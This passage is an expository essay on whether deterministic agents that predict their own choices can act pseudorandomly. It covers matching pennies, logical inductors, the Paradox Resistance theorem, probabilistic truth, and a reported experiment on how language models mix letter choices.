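# Can Deterministic Self-Prediction Produce Pseudorandom Choice?

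## Random choice, deterministic agents and uncertainty about computation

In game theory, the recommended strategy is sometimes to choose at random, and the simplest game where this happens is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn their own penny to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. Even keeps both coins if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. The table lists Even's payoff first.

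| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both show heads, Odd does better by switching to tails; once Odd shows tails, Even does better by switching too; and the chase goes round the table without end. Stability comes only with mixed strategies, which are rules that assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one action. Let Even show heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and a little algebra turns Even's average payoff per round into

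(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Odd's payoff is the negative of Even's. If q is above 1/2, Even does best by always showing heads, but Odd would then want to show only tails, which contradicts q being above 1/2. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out any q below 1/2, so q = 1/2. The same reasoning about Even's coin gives p = 1/2. The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone), in which both players show heads and tails with equal probability.

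To avoid being exploited, a player must choose heads and tails equally often and in an order the opponent can't predict. If Even plays heads with probability p and Odd knows p, Even loses an average of |2p − 1| pennies a round, which is a fifth of a penny when p = 0.6 and a whole penny when Even always makes the same choice. A player who alternates heads and tails plays each half the time but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. In general, an opponent who guesses the next choice correctly a fraction a of the time wins an average of 2a − 1 pennies a round, regardless of how they make the guesses.

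When a deterministic program plays, it returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. In any single round it shows either heads or tails, so it is hard to see what "heads with probability one half" could describe. The usual remedy is to give the program a source of randomness. But some agents form a probability for their own action and use it as an input when choosing that action, which is called self-prediction. Such an agent may not need a source of randomness, because its choices might be irregular enough by themselves. They would still be predictable to anyone with a copy of the program and enough time to run it.

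### Four meanings of "random"

Whether a program can choose at random depends on what one demands of a random choice. At least four different things go by the name:

- The agent takes the action with a stable frequency. Over a long run of decisions, the share of heads settles down to some number.
- The agent's own belief about its action is spread out. Before acting, it gives heads a probability well away from 0 and 1.
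- A given class of observers cannot predict the action. Nobody in the class can pick out rounds in which heads is more common, or less common, than it is overall.
- Successive actions are independent. The earlier rounds carry no information about the next one.

Stable frequency, unpredictability, independence between rounds and an agent's uncertainty about its own choice are different properties, and a player can easily have some without the rest. A player that alternates between heads and tails has a stable frequency, but its choices are neither unpredictable nor independent. A program that always shows heads might still give heads a probability of 50% each time if it has never worked out the consequences of its own source code. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a stable frequency and independent tosses, and no observer can improve on the prediction "heads, with probability 90%".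 In matching pennies, it would still lose an average of 0.8 pennies a round to an opponent who exploited the bias. To avoid such losses, a player needs to show heads half the time in a way that its actual opponent cannot predict better than chance. Independence matters because the opponent usually remembers the earlier rounds.

### Uncertainty about a fact with only one possible value

Spreading probability over several possible outputs needs a separate defence, because if a program has only one output and somebody knows the program, any probability other than 0 or 1 seems mistaken.

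*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the person may not have had time to work out what the program does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Thinking in a closed room will eventually reveal the digit, but never how the coin landed. Logical uncertainty is the second kind, uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one knows but that one has not had time to compute.

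A digit much further out, such as the 10^100th, has only one possible value. A reasoner with no quick way to find it should still give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, because about 10% of similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues add that they would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the digit was a 9. The 10% figure assumes that no efficient method for guessing far digits exists.

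Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10%. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same law requires a probability of 0. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. It arises from assuming logical omniscience, which means that a rational agent has already done every relevant computation. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that this assumption is unrealistic for bets on remote digits of pi. They also object that it produces contradictions when the agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent itself, as when the agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who has a copy of its program.

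### The logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues replace omniscience with a weaker standard. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns each logical sentence a probability every day, such that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk by betting against it.

The inductor can be pictured as a stock market. Each sentence is a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A good inductor should price sentences sensibly long before the deductive process proves or refutes them.

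A trader is an efficiently computable betting strategy whose trades vary continuously with the inductor's prices. "Efficiently" means that the time needed to write down the strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n. One of the paper's sample orders buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. A trader does not have to interpret a sentence or determine whether it is true to profit from it. If the sentence and its negation together cost less than a dollar, the trader can profit by buying one share of each.

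The continuity requirement ensures that there are prices at which the market clears. Each day's prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. A trader that buys below 50 cents and abruptly switches to selling at 50 cents or above may leave no price at which the market clears. If its orders change gradually instead, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. This matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is low.

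Suppose an inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times t by then, and every later purchase earns a guaranteed 50 cents. This trader exploits the market. In general, a trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The possible values on a given day are the values under each assignment of truth values that is consistent (by the rules for "and", "or" and "not") with the theorems published so far.

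Under this definition, a profit can count even if no share ever pays out. Suppose a trader spends 5 dollars on ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten shares of another at 30 cents each. If the deductive process later proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining scenario, even if neither sentence is ever proved on its own.

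Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, capping each trader's budget and giving successive traders smaller weights. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds a dollar, so neither it nor any trader within it exploits the market. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist because the traders' strategies are continuous. The whole procedure is deterministic, so even a price of 50 cents for a sentence involves no randomness.

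### Pseudorandom sequences

Pseudorandomness is an exact form of the third meaning listed above, unpredictability for a class of observers. A sequence is pseudorandom if a deterministic process produces it and no observer in a stated class can find a bias in it.

Garrabrant and colleagues define this for a sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Write t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for their truth values, 1 for a provable sentence and 0 for a refutable one. An observer picks out part of the sequence by attaching weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each between 0 and 1, with a sum that grows without limit. Weights of only 0 and 1 select an ordinary infinite subsequence, and fractional weights select a blurred one. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over a set of weightings if, for every weighting in the set,

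(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

This means that the frequency of truth is the same on every subsequence that the allowed observers can pick out. A strictly alternating sequence fails because giving weight 1 to the odd places and 0 to the even ones makes the ratio go to 0 or 1 instead of one half. A sequence generated by flipping a coin of bias p passes with probability 1.

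Whether a sequence counts as pseudorandom depends on which weightings the set contains. An observer with unlimited time could put all the weight on the true sentences, and then only sequences that are eventually all true or all false would count. For results about a logical inductor, the set consists of weightings that an observer can compute in polynomial time and that may also vary continuously with the inductor's prices. Access to the prices helps the observers considerably, because computing them may have taken far more time than the observers have.

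The paper's recurring example uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write out in full. The nth sentence in the sequence is "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", which is easy to write but would take far too long to check. The nth digit of pi would not work, because an observer with time polynomial in n can compute it. If no observer in the class can predict the digits at the Ackermann positions, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%, and a theorem then guarantees that the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

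The proof is typical of arguments about logical inductors. Suppose the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, but the price keeps dipping below p by some fixed margin. A trader can compute when the dips happen and buy then. Its purchases are therefore one of the allowed weightings, so a fraction p of them must pay out, and the trader gains the margin on each share on average. It limits its risk by never holding more than one unresolved share in total. Its profits would grow without bound, which is impossible against a logical inductor, so the dips must stop. A comment on *What would I do*, a post about self-prediction in simple algorithms, describes the same method for proofs about agents that predict themselves: assume that the probability does not converge as claimed, and ask how a trader could profit from that.

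A sequence can be pseudorandom in this sense without its terms being independent. Suppose a sequence uses each far digit twice, so that the first two sentences both assert that one such digit is even, the next two assert the same of another digit, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, the sequence is still pseudorandom with frequency one half, because an observer who cannot compute the first sentence in time gains nothing from knowing that the second has the same truth value. But the two sentences in each pair always agree, so a player who chose heads and tails by this sequence would lose the second round of each pair to an opponent who watched the coins, an average loss of half a penny a round. The observers in the definition learn an answer only by computing it or by reading it off the prices, whereas this opponent sees each coin after it is played. A claim that a choice is unpredictable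 therefore has to specify what the observers can see as well as how long they can compute.

Stable frequency can also fail when 50% is a reasonable belief for each sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where a single far digit of pi decides whether all the sentences in a cluster are true. Each cluster has more sentences than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall share of true sentences swings up and down forever. To cover such cases, they weaken the definition to consider only "patient" weightings of the sentences. The weights between day n and a later day f(n), by which the answer to an earlier sentence could have come in, may add up to no more than a fixed constant. Under this definition the clusters do have a frequency of one half, and the inductor's prices converge to it.

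### Calibration and the missing deadline

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give probability p happen with frequency about p. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is badly calibrated if it rains on eighty of them.

The theorem for logical inductors covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. Suppose the price of the day's sentence lies between two bounds, say 0.79 and 0.81, on infinitely many days. If the frequency of truth on those days converges, its limit is within the bounds. Otherwise, it repeatedly returns to them or comes arbitrarily close. The clusters show how weak the guarantee is when the frequency does not converge. An inductor that prices each of a billion consecutive true sentences at 0.5 has a very poor record, and pricing a longer cluster of false sentences the same way does not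 improve it.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true too rarely can raise the average by assigning 80% to some statements that are certain to be true. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated on the alternating sequence but misses its obvious pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. On every subsequence that the polynomial-time observers can pick out, the average difference between price and truth value converges to zero if it converges at all. If the earlier answers become available before the inductor has to price the next sentence, the average difference always converges to zero.

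A logical inductor can also price sentences about an agent's own actions, such as "the agent shows heads on day n." Suppose an agent consults a logical inductor about these sentences and the price is near 0.3 on infinitely many days. Then the agent shows heads on about 30% of those days, if the frequency settles. Calibration thus ties the agent's belief to the frequency of its behaviour, without any coin flips. But calibration doesn't guarantee that any agent has such prices. For example, if a program always shows heads, the price will soon be near 1 dollar.

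The theorems about logical inductors hold in the limit and don't bound how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to zero, and the same is true for any finite number of days. There is also no general way to compute how long convergence will take. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other level below a dollar. One could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by waiting to see whether a proof appeared or the price broke the rule first. No algorithm can decide this for a theory strong enough to represent computable functions. Later results that give an agent's long-run frequency as an exact number therefore don't determine what the agent does in its first thousand rounds, or in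 any other finite number of rounds.

### Randomness put in by hand

A designer can easily make a program's behaviour random by connecting it to a source of randomness, such as a physical coin or a generator with a secret seed, which deterministically expands a short hidden number into a long irregular sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could do the same with a logical inductor by adding a random bit to the market each day, but they do not pursue the idea. In each case, the designer decides whether to include randomness and how much, and the program's reasoning plays no part in producing it. The agent is uncertain about its next action for the same reason that anyone is uncertain about a coin toss.

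The other possible source is the agent's reasoning about itself. Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), says that nobody can tell you what you are going to do, because you may listen to the prediction and then do the opposite. She adds that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses at once, so it is more complex than any of them and too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. A logical inductor offers a way around this because it can assign a probability to the output of a computation it has no time to run, including the one that will determine the agent's choice. If the choice depends on that probability, a confident forecast can lead the agent to act against it, and any resulting irregularity comes from the program alone.

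## A sentence that says its own probability is low

A forecast can undermine itself even when nobody acts on it. This can happen when a logical inductor assigns a probability to a sentence whose truth depends on that probability. For a fixed number p between 0 and 1, such as 0.8, Garrabrant and colleagues define a sentence χₙ (χ is the Greek letter chi) for each day n, which is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below p on day n. They prove that this probability tends to p as n grows. An agent that predicts its own choice and does the opposite faces the same problem, with an action in place of the sentence.

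### How a sentence can refer to itself

Sentences of arithmetic are about whole numbers, so it is not obvious how one could be about its own price. Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and formula a code number, which turns claims about sentences into claims about numbers. Arithmetic can also describe prices, because a logical inductor is a computable procedure and Peano arithmetic can describe the output of any such procedure. "The sentence with code x has a price below p on day n" is therefore a formula of arithmetic with a blank, x. Putting a number in the blank is quick, even if calculating the price would take a very long time, because it only requires writing out the definition of the price.

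One obstacle remains. Under the usual ways of coding, a sentence's code is larger than any number written out inside it, so a sentence can't simply contain its own code. The diagonal lemma gets round this with a sentence that contains a recipe for itself. The trick also works in English:

> If you write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, you get a sentence that costs less than 80 cents on day n: "If you write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, you get a sentence that costs less than 80 cents on day n:"

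Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole sentence above, so the sentence is about its own price.

The arithmetic counterpart of writing the phrase twice is filling a formula's blank with the formula's own code. Let F(x) be the formula about prices, and let s(x) be the code of the sentence formed by putting the number x in the blank of the formula with code x. F(s(x)) is also a formula with one blank, so let k be its code. Putting k in this blank gives F(s(k)), which is true exactly when the sentence with code s(k) has a price below p. By the definition of s, that sentence is the formula with code k with k in its blank, which is F(s(k)) itself. This sentence is χₙ. The same construction works for any formula with one blank.

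The best-known sentence similar to χₙ is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Garrabrant and colleagues think χₙ is closer to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day when he does not expect it.

### Why every exact price seems wrong

With p = 0.8, the price on day n determines whether χₙ is true, and therefore which trade would have been profitable. A seller receives the price immediately and owes a dollar only if χₙ is true.

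| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | true | buy | $0.50 |
| $0.75 | true | buy | $0.25 |
| $0.79 | true | buy | $0.21 |
| $0.80 | false | sell | $0.80 |
| $0.85 | false | sell | $0.85 |

A reasoner who notices that their probability is 0.79 can infer that the sentence is true and raise the probability to 1. The sentence is now false, so they lower the probability to 0, which makes the sentence true again. Stopping at exactly 0.8 doesn't help, because a reasoner who knows that their probability is 0.8 also knows that the sentence is false. The loop depends on the reasoner knowing their current probability exactly.

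The profits stay well above zero as the price approaches 0.8. At a price of $0.7999, a buyer makes just over 20 cents, and at $0.8001 a seller makes about 80. Moving the price closer to 0.8 therefore protects only against traders who see the price slightly imprecisely, not against a trader who can always tell which side of 0.8 it is on.

### The theorem and the trader behind it

The result is called the Paradox Resistance theorem. Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose the theory proves, for every n, that χₙ is true if and only if its price on day n is below p. Then the price of χₙ on day n converges to p.

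The theorem concerns a new sentence each day. Once day n is over, the truth of χₙ depends only on a finished calculation, so the deductive process eventually proves or refutes χₙ, and the price of χₙ goes to 1 or 0 rather than staying near p.

To prove the theorem, suppose first that the price of the day's sentence is too low on infinitely many days, for example 0.75 or less when p = 0.8. On each such day, a trader buys one share. Because the price is below 0.8, χₙ is true, so the share will eventually be worth a dollar and the trader makes at least 25 cents.

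However, until a proof of χₙ appears, some of the truth assignments that count towards the trader's possible losses make χₙ false, and under those the share is worth nothing and the trader has lost 75 cents. The proof may take very long to appear because it has to reproduce the inductor's calculation for day n. If the trader bought a share at every opportunity, it might spend thousands of dollars before the first proof appeared, and its possible losses might have no limit.

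Instead, the trader holds at most one unsettled share. After each purchase, it waits for the proof before looking for another day with a price of 0.75 or less. Once k purchases have paid out, it has made at least 0.25k dollars, and it can lose at most 75 cents on its open bet. It is therefore never down more than 75 cents, and its profit grows without limit despite the long waits, because there are infinitely many suitable days. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

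Now suppose the price is 0.85 or more on infinitely many days. A second trader sells one share on such a day and collects at least 85 cents. Because the price is above 0.8, the sentence is false, and the trader never pays out. Until the sentence is refuted, the trader could at worst owe a dollar, a loss of at most 15 cents. By keeping one bet open at a time, it too would make unlimited profit at limited risk. Both arguments work for any margin in place of 0.05 and any p in place of 0.8, so the price converges to p.

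As described, both traders break the rules by jumping from no trade to a full share at a particular price. The buyer can easily fix this by ordering a full share at prices up to 0.75, nothing at 0.775 or above, and a fraction that falls linearly from one to zero in between, while keeping its total unsettled holdings to at most one share. Everything it buys still costs less than 80 cents on the day it is bought, so it eventually pays out. The seller can phase in its sales between 0.825 and 0.85 in the same way.

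Garrabrant and colleagues write the proof more compactly. They take a weight that is 0 when the price is p or more, rises as the price falls, and reaches 1 once the price is at least 1/n below p. The weight times (1 − the truth value of χₙ) is always zero because χₙ is true whenever the weight is positive. A general theorem about logical inductors then implies that the weight times (1 − the price of χₙ) tends to zero. But if the price were repeatedly below p by a fixed margin, the weight would be 1 on all but finitely many of those days and 1 minus the price would be more than 1 − p, so the product could not tend to zero. A similar product rules out prices that are repeatedly too high.

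### Why traders may not switch sharply

The definition of a trader rules out buying at every price below 0.8 and selling at every price from 0.8 upwards. By the table above, a trader that did this would make at least 20 cents a share whatever the price. It would exploit every possible market, so logical inductors could not exist.

The continuity condition excludes this trader, and the construction of the inductor uses that condition. Let T(v) be the number of shares of χₙ that a trader orders at price v, with sales counted as negative. Garrabrant and colleagues adjust a trial price v to v + T(v), replacing results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. If the adjustment leaves a price unchanged, the trader either places no order, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and it can't profit from any of these.

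Suppose the sharp trader orders one share at a time. The adjustment moves every price below 0.8 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged. If the orders instead vary continuously with the price, so does the adjusted price minus the original price. This difference is at least zero when v = 0 and at most zero when v = 1, so it is zero at some price, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. When traders place orders for several sentences at once, each order can depend on all the prices, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this one-dimensional argument.

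For example, suppose the sharp trader is replaced with one that buys a full share at 0.79, sells a full share at 0.81 and changes its order linearly in between, so that T(v) = (0.8 − v)/0.01. If it is alone in the market, the price settles at 0.8. If a second trader buys a tenth of a share whatever the price, the total order is zero at a price of 0.801. This makes χₙ false, and the second trader loses the 8 cents it paid. If it sells a tenth of a share instead, the price settles at 0.799, χₙ is true, and the second trader pays out 10 cents after receiving only 8. Either way, its own order moves the price to the side of 0.8 on which it loses money. A trader that buys every day, or sells every day, will therefore use up its budget unless other traders push the price back.

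### Who can tell which side of p the price is on

In this example, a difference of a tenth of a cent decides whether the sentence is true, and on later days the difference can be far smaller. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the stable price as so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it is on. By every efficient method of inspection, it looks 80% likely to be below 80 cents and 20% likely to be above. At these odds, a buyer has an 80% chance of gaining 20 cents and a 20% chance of losing 80 cents, so the average gain is zero. If the price looked more than 80% likely to be below 80 cents, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely, they would sell. The share of these sentences that turn out true in the long run depends on the same balance.

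Two limits keep traders from detecting more. First, a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so on each day some shifts in the price are too small to change its orders much. A trader can make its orders more sensitive from one day to the next, but never infinitely sensitive. Second, a trader can't avoid this imprecision by calculating the price itself, because its running time is only polynomial in n and the inductor's calculation takes far longer. After day n, anyone with a powerful enough computer can recompute the price and determine whether χₙ is true, though they need more and more decimal places as n grows because the prices get ever closer to 0.8.

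The inductor's algorithm computes each price as an exact fraction, but its probabilities for sentences about that price do not reflect the exact value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an Introspection theorem about these probabilities. Take two bounds, a and b. If the price of the day's sentence lies between them and is not too close to either, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is between a and b. If the price is clearly outside the bounds, this probability is close to 0. The margin that counts as too close can shrink towards zero over time, but the theorem does not cover prices within that margin of a bound. With p = 0.8, a logical inductor thus becomes almost certain that the price of χₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81, but its probability that the price is below 0.8 stays near 0.8, because that claim is equivalent to χₙ.

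The distinction between exact and approximate self-knowledge also matters when a sentence refers to its own future price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on some future day is below 0.5. Conditional on that price being exactly 0.5, a logical inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, since it would then be false. Conditional on the price being extremely close to 0.5, it assigns a probability of roughly 0.5.

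Garrabrant and colleagues offer a human version. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that at 10 o'clock tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become very confident that the claim is true, you have reason to lower your confidence, and if you become confident that it is false, you have reason to raise it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theory, your probability ends up so close to 80% that you don't know whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%, and you think there is about an 80% chance that it will.

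### Probabilistic truth

An earlier result had dealt with such sentences by giving up exact self-knowledge. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced it as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote the draft after a workshop at MIRI.

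*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states Tarski's theorem for arithmetic as the claim that no formula with one blank is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would produce a liar sentence, true exactly when the formula is not true of that sentence's own code. Replacing truth with probability does not by itself avoid the theorem. No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, because such a definition would also define truth.

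One standard response is to define truth for each language only in a richer language, which requires an infinite hierarchy of languages. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI explains that languages of this second kind can't test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many ordinary self-referential statements become undefined along with the paradoxes. Christiano and his co-authors keep a single language and assign probabilities to its sentences.

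*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a detailed guide to the draft, explains the construction. Start with a theory and a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P has to be coherent, which means that some probability distribution over the possible models of the theory (the structures in which its axioms hold) gives each sentence φ the probability P(φ). Then add a symbol Pr to the language that is meant to stand for P itself. Ideally, the function would know its own values exactly. For all rational numbers a and b,

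a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent function P meets this condition. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the condition implies that P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1", and hence to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1", and the condition read from right to left implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

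The solution is to keep only the left-to-right implication. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, but assigning probability 1 to that statement no longer guarantees that it is exactly true. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < p", for some p between 0 and 1. If P(G) were below p, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) < p" and therefore to G. If P(G) were above p, P would assign probability 0 to "Pr(G) < p" and therefore to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = p.

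This value is consistent because P does not assign probability 1 to Pr(G) being exactly p. For every positive margin, it assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) being within that margin of p. It also assigns probability p to Pr(G) being below p, because G is equivalent to that claim, and 1 − p to Pr(G) being p or more. In the models where Pr(G) is below p, the gap is smaller than every positive rational number. The draft concludes that accepting an infinitely small error is enough to avoid the contradiction from the liar sentence, and that Tarski's obstacle arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision.

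Christiano and his co-authors also use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable function exists. They start with any coherent function P′ that assigns probability 1 to the theory's axioms. They then consider all the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to the axioms and to every statement of the form "Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b" that is true when Pr stands for P′. Many functions may qualify, so the map takes each P′ to a set of functions. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to such maps, but Kakutani's extension of it does, and it yields a function that belongs to its own set. This function describes its own probabilities correctly in the relaxed sense.

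A function can satisfy the relaxed principle without being certain that it does, but a contradiction follows if it gives probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a related result about certainty. Suppose a system of axioms gives probability 1 to everything it proves, and one of its axioms is that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it does also has probability 1. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by the axiom "λ has probability 1" would too. That statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. The system has therefore proved that λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ, so λ must have probability 1, a contradiction.

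Logical inductors and the 2013 function both avoid contradiction by representing their own probabilities inexactly where exactness would cause one. The 2013 construction uses a single fixed function that gives the sentence a probability of exactly p, with only infinitely small uncertainty about that value. Kakutani's theorem shows that this function exists, but the proof gives no method for computing it. A logical inductor is computable, and its price for χₙ on a given day may differ from p by an ordinary positive amount, which shrinks to zero over time. Comparing the price with p settles whether each χₙ is true, so anyone can eventually check it. Reflective oracles, a later device for answering questions about programs that consult the same oracle, can instead answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

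## An agent that predicts its choice and does the opposite

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical inductors, described two agents of this kind in a 2020 talk. The simpler one chooses between left and right every day. It obtains a probability that it will go left that day, then goes left if the probability is below 1/2 and right otherwise. The other agent follows the same rule with a threshold p in place of 1/2. With p close to 0, it rarely goes left, which is useful for exploration.

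Garrabrant suggests that instead of telling a program to flip a coin, a designer can tell it to "try to predict what you would do, then do the opposite". He argues that an agent that went left too often would learn to expect this and go right, and that the same correction applies if it goes right too often. By this reasoning, the agent with threshold p must go left with probability p.

With a threshold of 1/2, the agent takes whichever action it forecasts as less likely, so a predictor that had to name the likelier action would be wrong every time. With other thresholds, the agent sometimes takes the action it forecasts as more likely. If p = 0.8 and the forecast for left is 70%, the agent goes left because 70% is below the threshold. It goes right only when the forecast for left reaches 80%.

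This argument is about how often the agent goes left. A substitute for a coin must also be unpredictable, and whether the agent is unpredictable depends on the predictor inside it.

### A predictor that only counts

Suppose the agent estimates its probability of going left from its past choices, using the rule

(lefts so far + 1) / (rounds so far + 2).

The estimate starts at 1/2 and then stays close to the share of lefts so far. With a threshold of 1/2, the first five rounds go as follows.

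| Round | Lefts so far | Estimate for left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | right |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2/4 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | left |
| 5 | 2 | 3/6 | right |

The agent alternates forever. It goes left half the time, as Garrabrant's argument requires, but the pattern is obvious.

With a threshold of 0.8, the choices are LLLR and then LLLLR over and over, because four lefts raise the estimate to 0.8 and a right lowers it again. This is more regular than a coin would be. After n rounds, the number of lefts is always within one of 0.8n, whereas a coin that lands heads 80% of the time typically misses its expected number of heads by about 40 after 10,000 tosses. A threshold such as 1/√2 produces a sequence that never repeats exactly, but anyone who knows the rule can still compute it in moments.

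A better predictor could detect the alternation by keeping separate counts for rounds that follow a left and rounds that follow a right, and applying the same formula to the relevant counts. With this predictor and a threshold of 1/2, the agent settles into repeating RRLL. Left and right are then equally common after either choice, so an opponent who looks back only one round gains nothing. But an opponent who looks back two rounds wins every time, because the agent always does the opposite of what it did two rounds earlier.

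| What the predictor's counts depend on | Pattern the choices settle into | How far back an opponent must look to predict every choice |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | RL | one round |
| the last choice | RRLL | two rounds |
| the last two choices | RRRLLLRL | three rounds |

The bottom pattern contains each of the eight possible sequences of three choices exactly once per cycle. More generally, a predictor that looks back k rounds leads to a cycle of 2^(k+1) choices in which every sequence of k + 1 choices appears once. With k = 10, the cycle is 2,048 rounds long. An opponent has to look back at least eleven rounds to find any bias in it, and can then predict every choice.

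The agent therefore removes the patterns its own predictor can detect, but no others. Observers whose methods the predictor already covers cannot predict its choices, but an observer with a slightly better method may predict every choice.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found similar patterns in language models, which generate text by sampling one word or piece of a word at a time. Foster told six models to choose a target letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, ten times in a row. The models saw a list of their earlier choices in one condition but not in the control condition. When the stated probability was one half, Gemma 4 chose the target letter 74% of the time without the list and 50% with it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it 94% of the time without the list and 55% with it. With the list, five of the six models chose the target letter between 49% and 55%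 of the time, but these five switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, although ten fair tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the target letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched only 41% of the time and chose the target letter 65% of the time at a stated probability of one half. The experiment shows that access to one's past choices can correct a frequency while making each choice easier to guess from the one before. It doesn't show that these models alternate for the same reason as the counting agent, because nobody gave them a self-prediction rule.

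### A logical inductor as the predictor

A logical inductor covers far more methods than any of these counting rules, because no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Suppose the agent reads the inductor's price on day n for the sentence "the agent goes left on day n", and goes left if the price is below p. The sentence is then true exactly when its price is below p, so by the Paradox Resistance theorem its price tends to p.

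Convergence of the prices to 0.8 does not by itself determine how often the agent goes left. If the prices were 0.79, 0.799, 0.7999 and so on, they would converge to 0.8, but an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would go left every day. Ruling this out requires the property of logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues call Recurring Unbiasedness.

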